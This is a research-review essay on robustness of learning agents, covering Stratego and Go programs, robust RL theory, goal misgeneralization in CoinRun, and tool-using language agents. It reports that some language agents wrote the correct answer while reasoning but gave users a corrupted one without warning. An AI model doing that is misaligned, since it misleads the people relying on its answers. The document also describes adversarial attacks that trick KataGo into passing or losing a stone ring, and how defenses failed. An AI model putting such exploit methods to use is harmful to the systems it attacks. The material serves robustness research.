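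*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos learned by self-play, and the researchers reduced both the strength of the regularization and the size of the updates as training went on. When they weakened the regularization too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost most of its randomness. It had trouble learning further and often became easy to exploit.

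Ataraxos also needed regularization during matches, when it samples possible arrangements of the enemy pieces, plays out candidate moves and adjusts its strategy. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without a penalty for departing from the trained strategy, the same search lowered the rating to 1,733. Hidden information did not prevent this brittle solution, which Sokota and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the play of the program's own network, the opponent in the simulated games.

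Fog-of-war chess also has no chance moves. Players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. A million positions are often consistent with what a player has seen. Obscuro keeps a list of these positions, samples a few hundred and computes an approximate equilibrium of the resulting game.

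Obscuro has to randomize its moves, but it plays better when it randomizes less. It randomizes only when it estimates that doing so is safe, and then among at most three moves. This version scored 70% over 1,000 games against one without these limits. An approximate equilibrium probably gives some weight to bad moves, and the limits remove many of them. But the test did not measure exploitability, and a well-prepared opponent might benefit from the greater predictability. Obscuro is also weak evidence about learning, because it evaluates positions with Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess.

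### Whether the game or the algorithm helps

Hiding moves can make a small game far larger. Ordinary tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions. In the hidden version that Rudolph and colleagues used, players discover an opponent's mark only by trying to play on the same square, and a strategy has to cover about 6 million information sets. Many of these rarely matter, but nothing in this comparison suggests that hiding the moves would make the game easier to learn.

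A random deal or map can still add variety to training, but this may not be enough for a program to learn. In Generals.io, an online war game, players see only their own territory and its immediate surroundings, and chance determines only the map and the starting positions. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program by plain self-play with an entropy bonus. It beat the two top-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. But training failed when it began on full-size maps, because a program that moves at random almost never captures the enemy base. They had to start with the two bases 2 to 6 squares apart and increase the distance as the program improved.

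Straka and colleagues also found that a running average of a large network's parameters beat the latest version at every checkpoint after the early part of training, by a mean of 65 rating points. Averaging parameters is not the same as averaging strategies, so the proof for CFR doesn't apply. They suggest that the average retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

Poker better supports a narrower claim, that hidden information rewards strategies that are hard to exploit. Even this depends on the algorithm, since four programs built for the same game, with the same hidden cards, performed very differently when Moravčík and colleagues tested them for weaknesses. Their method gives a lower bound on exploitability. Three older programs, which had solved simplified versions of the game, could lose at least 3,300 to 4,675 mbb per hand, several times as much as a player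 who always folds. The method found no way to beat DeepStack, although a more thorough search might.

Similarly, in Stratego, Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash, and became much stronger. Both programs used regularization, so the comparison does not show how much regularization contributes, but both also played with the same hidden pieces. Hidden information makes predictable play a disadvantage only when an opponent exploits it. During self-play, the opponent is another copy of the learner, and it may miss a weakness that a person would find. This also happens in games without hidden information, such as Go, where people have found ways to beat otherwise superhuman programs.

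## What this means for deployed agents

The Go programs that people can beat were trained by self-play with random moves mixed in. This prepared them for positions that arise in ordinary play, but not for those an opponent sets up on purpose. Whether noise in training makes an agent robust depends on what it faces in use: the same kind of chance as in training, a new condition, or an adversary who searches for its mistakes.

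Suppose an agent fails in a set $F$ of situations that make up 0.1% of its training. Let $P(F)$ be this share and $Q(F)$ the share in use. If no situation is more than $c$ times as common in use as in training, then

$$Q(F)\le c\,P(F)$$

If chance works as it did in training, $c$ is 1 and the failure rate stays at 0.1%. If some situations become ten times as common, the failure rate is at most 1%. If situations arise that never occurred in training, $c$ is infinite and there is no upper limit on the failure rate. An adversary who can bring about any situation in $F$ can make the agent fail every time, however rare those situations were in training. Noise in training can shrink $F$ by giving the agent practice, and it can lower $c$ by making unusual situations less rare. But training with noise can also make the agent perform worse, even when it later faces the same kind of noise, as the indoor-training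 effect shows.

### An adversary who sometimes takes over

Random slips in an agent's actions are rarely the worst possible ones. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained agents to handle the worst slips. In their probabilistic version, an adversary chooses the action instead of the agent with probability $\alpha$. In their noisy version, the environment always carries out a blend, $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$.

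On the path along the cliff, where one action in four leads over the edge, the detour becomes the better route once about 0.8% of steps are random. If an adversary chooses those steps, 0.2% is enough. In general, the probabilistic version prepares the agent for every world of the form

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha P(s'\mid s,\bar a)$$

with the rewards mixed in the same way. This set covers disturbances that act like one of the agent's own actions, such as a sudden push on a robot. It does not cover a ghost that jumps across a maze, because no action of the agent could have caused that.

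The noisy version can require the agent to act at random. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the reward is the size of the blended action, $|a+\bar a|/2$. The adversary can cancel any fixed action by choosing its opposite, which makes the reward 0. But if the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, it averages 0.5 whatever the adversary does. In the probabilistic version, always choosing 1 earns at least 0.5 on average, because the agent's action takes effect half the time. Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version always has an optimal policy without randomness.

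They then trained simulated robots with $\alpha=0.1$ and tested them with body masses not used in training and with random actions. On most robots, both versions did better than ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot. When the adversary affected the learning targets but not the data, the noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version lost it. The probabilistic version therefore seems to depend partly on the varied experience the adversary provides. It did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task. The proof that training converges applies to the probabilistic version with exact calculations, so the method is a heuristic when used with neural networks.

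### What an entropy bonus protects against

Maximum-entropy methods such as SAC reward the agent for acting randomly. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that this protects the agent against certain changes in the reward and the environment, even without an explicit adversary.

The reward result is easiest to see for a single choice among $A$ actions. An adversary who knows the policy $\pi$ lowers the reward for each action by an amount $d(a)$, or raises it if $d(a)$ is negative, subject to the limit $\sum_a e^{d(a)}\le A$. The most harmful choice is $d(a)=\ln(A\,\pi(a))$, which cuts the reward most for the actions that the agent takes most often. The agent's expected reward is then

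$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)+\mathcal H(\pi)-\ln A$$

where $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. Apart from the constant $\ln A$, this is exactly what a maximum-entropy agent maximizes.

With two actions worth 2 and 1, the best policy by this measure takes the better action 73% of the time. It averages 1.73 with the original rewards and 1.62 with the worst allowed change to them. Always taking the better action earns 2 with the original rewards but 1.31 in the worst case. The protection comes from the randomness, so it disappears if engineers make the policy deterministic after training, as they often do.

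The guarantee for changed environments is more limited. It applies only if the agent trains on a pessimistic reward, which for episodes of $T$ steps is

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H(s'\mid s,a)$$

The second term favors actions with random outcomes, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. If $p$ stands for the original transition probabilities and $\tilde p$ for the changed ones, the guarantee covers changes with

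$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_t\log\iint\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\,da\,ds'\Big)\le\epsilon$$

where the limit $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode. A more random policy therefore has a wider guarantee, and small entropy bonuses give little protection. If a new wall makes a previously possible move impossible, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee does not apply. In a continuous world, it also requires some noise in the transitions, since a deterministic transition has no finite entropy.

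The experiments went further than the proof. In a puck-pushing task, agents trained with an entropy bonus often got around a new obstacle, while agents trained without it almost always hit it. In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole that an adversary had moved. Both kinds of agent handled small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy agent handled shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither handled larger ones. The maximum-entropy agents had learned several ways to do each task, so some still worked after the change. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy worked less well. In a navigation task, this noise got the agent past a new obstacle but also pushed it into areas with heavy penalties, while the maximum-entropy agent acted randomly only where it was safe.

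### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A finished agent faces a much harder test from adversaries who can study it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Their attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than itself. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

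Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into passing while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Even with ten million steps per move, the original KataGo lost 72% of its games.

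Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they did not win by playing Go well. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already started some training games from positions typical of the ring attack, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games against the latest attacker. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

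| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
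| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Defending with more search made some attacks much weaker, and in the nine-round experiment each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained against. But none of them learned a general defense against rings, although a human player can learn one easily. The final attacker needed 26% as much computing power as the defender, and the separate attacker needed less than 5%.

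Since a different network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, where the opponent shares the program's blind spots. Random moves are also unlikely to expose those blind spots, because an attacker needs a long series of deliberate moves to build the ring.

### The limits of poker's guarantee

A poker strategy with low exploitability limits what any opponent can win, even one who trains against it. Counterfactual regret minimization achieves this by working through every information set, including those that rarely arise in good play. Go also has two players with opposite interests, so a strategy with no weaknesses exists. But Go has about $10^{172}$ positions, too many to calculate how exploitable KataGo is. An attacker's win rate gives only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, so a failed attack does not prove that it is safe.

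The proof behind the guarantee does not apply to open-ended tasks. An assistant that books travel deals with a user, several companies and perhaps a fraudster. One party's gain is not necessarily another's loss, so the payoffs do not cancel out as the proof requires. Nobody can list all the possible moves either, since a web page can contain any text.

Even a perfect equilibrium strategy guarantees only the value of the game. In two-player poker, that means coming close to breaking even over many hands, which is worth having. But if an attacker controls every tool that an assistant uses, the best guaranteed result may be no better than doing nothing. Engineers then gain more by limiting what an attacker can control than by optimizing for the worst case.

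### Running past the coin

Agents can also fail badly without an adversary. In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right end of every level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned to handle new terrain, but not that the goal was to reach the coin.

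In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. This is weak evidence of partial success, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin at a random place in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. If $q$ is the share of levels with a moved coin and $b$ is the chance of hitting it by accident, an agent that seeks the coin collects it more often than one that runs right, by

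$$q\,(1-b)$$

With $q=2\%$ and $b=55.5\%$, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but running right still fails in about 890 of 100,000 levels. In the other levels, both policies lead to the same place, so the only possible advantage of running right is that it may be easier to learn.

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, seeking the coin and seeking that end earn the same reward. Sticky actions, new obstacles and different backgrounds can make an agent better at reaching the end, but they don't distinguish the two goals.

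How much the coin has to move depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a maze, with cheese near the upper right corner. Agents still headed for the corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training. When the cheese is always close to the corner, going there first takes only a little longer.

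An object's appearance can also be a false cue. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went to the gem 89% of the time. Varying the position of the yellow line would not have shown them whether color or shape mattered.

### Language models with unreliable tools

Visible tool failures are relatively easy for an agent to handle if it retries. Suppose a task needs five tool calls and each fails 40% of the time. An agent that never retries finishes $0.6^5$, or 8%, of tasks. If it can try each call up to three times, it finishes $(1-0.4^3)^5$, or 72%.

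*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested assistants that offer help to simulated users, with tools failing 10%, 20% or 40% of the time. At the highest rate, a Claude model still completed 40–45% of tasks and a Qwen model 18–20%, while a Llama model fell from 20% to 8%. When irrelevant notifications became more frequent, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 did noticeably worse, but Claude did not. In both tests, the simulated users accepted the assistants' proposals about as often as before, so acceptance rates alone would not have revealed the failures.

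Wrong answers that look right are harder. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on its own, a search tool is right 95% of the time, and the two disagree. If their errors are independent and one of them is right, the tool is right with probability

$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.05}\approx0.83$$

and the agent should follow it. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, this falls to 0.27, and the agent should trust itself. An agent that has trained only with reliable tools has no reason to learn the difference. Like running right in CoinRun, always following the tool works perfectly well until conditions change.

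*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, the agents adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. They often abandoned answers they had got right without tools. Some wrote down the correct answer while reasoning but gave the user the corrupted one, usually without a warning. Additional training helped only a little.

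*AgentRobustBench* tests more directly whether varied training helps, by evaluating 21 models on 199 tool-use examples and 22 kinds of disturbance. Misspelled or reworded text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Temporary tool errors lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. For example, a wrong tool's name might end in "Fast" or "Budget" although its description listed a higher cost. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

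The researchers trained a small model on disturbed examples and compared it with a publicly available version of the same model that another team had trained on ordinary ones. Both were right on about 64% of undisturbed tests, but training on disturbed examples raised accuracy on disturbed tests from 40.4% to 46.3%.

Accuracy on cases with misleading names was 18.8% with ordinary training, 23.0% after training on other disturbances, and 30.3% when an equally large training set also included misleading names. Training on other disturbances helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came from making that specific cue unreliable during training, as in CoinRun.

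Training with disturbances also seemed to help with temporary tool errors, which it did not include. These errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points after ordinary training and by 23.1 after training with disturbances, which *AgentRobustBench* interprets as transfer to new conditions. But they lowered it by only 23.7 points before either kind of training. Accuracy after an error was 37.1% for the original model, 32.3% after ordinary training and 41.2% after training with disturbances, so about half of the 9-point difference between the two trained models comes from avoiding a loss that ordinary training caused. The model trained with disturbances gave up in about 240 of the 1,194 cases, compared with 380 after ordinary training, but it made slightly more wrong calls.

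In the earlier experiment with noisy users and tools, adding noise to every attempt lowered scores, while mixing clean and noisy attempts raised them. In *AgentRobustBench*, disturbing every example worked as well as disturbing half. The results may differ because *AgentRobustBench* examples require a single decision with a known correct answer, whereas noise in a long task can ruin an attempt early and leave the agent little to learn from.

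Chen and colleagues also found that the smaller model trained with noise made fewer tool calls in noisy retail tasks, 11.4 per task compared with 13.7 after training without noise. Its messages to users were about twice as long. The training noise included vague requests and incomplete tool results, but the comparison removed all kinds of noise together, so the results do not show how well the agents learned to deal with missing information. The test, which several of the same researchers built, used similar noise, disturbing both users' requests and tool results. The gains are therefore good evidence of robustness to familiar kinds of noise, but weaker evidence of robustness to new ones.

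### What repeated runs reveal

An average score can hide whether an agent fails on a few tasks every time or on every task occasionally. Chen and colleagues ran each task four times and reported both the average success rate and the share of tasks that the agent completed at least once. In the noisy delivery test, the smaller model trained with noise averaged 21.5% and completed 34 of 100 tasks at least once. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have completed about 62 at least once. Its 86 successes in 400 attempts came from those 34 tasks, so it succeeded in 63% of its attempts at them. It completed at most 17 tasks all four times.

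The model trained without noise completed 26 tasks at least once and succeeded in 62% of its attempts at them. Training with noise therefore increased the number of tasks the agent could do but hardly changed how consistently it did them. In the other five areas, consistency changed by between −3 and +5 percentage points. The agent may have been least reliable on the tasks it had only just learned, which could hide some improvement on the others.

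The choice of statistic also matters. Flageat and colleagues imagine a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns it the other 15%. A second robot always cooks a slightly worse breakfast, and both have the same average score. To take consistency into account, they propose

$$\text{score}=\text{average return}-k\times\text{spread}$$

where the user chooses $k$. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the results from their own median. This measure resists the influence of rare extreme results, but it fails on their own example. The first robot's median result is an excellent breakfast, and at least half of its breakfasts match that exactly, so its spread is zero. For an agent in use, the burned breakfasts are what matters, and a failure rate or the average of the worst 5% of results would reveal them.

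Rare failures take many runs to find. An agent that succeeds in all 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of passing them all. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail about ten times a day. The runs also have to include the kinds of randomness the agent will face in deployment. *AgentRobustBench* removes randomness from the models' answers, so its margins of error reflect the choice of examples and not how much an agent varies between attempts.

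Repeating the same test can't reveal that an agent relies on a false cue. An agent that runs right will pass every CoinRun test with the coin at the end, just as the Brute could repeat its best Atari score indefinitely. A better test changes one cue at a time, includes kinds of disturbance absent from training, and compares the agent with a simple policy that follows the suspected cue. Without that comparison, collecting 59% of the moved coins might have seemed a reasonable result.

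Developers should test agents against attackers that can adapt to the finished agent, and should report how much computing power both sides used. After training on the added positions, KataGo never lost to the original ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that attacker against the defended program, with 8% of the computing power used for the defense, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.
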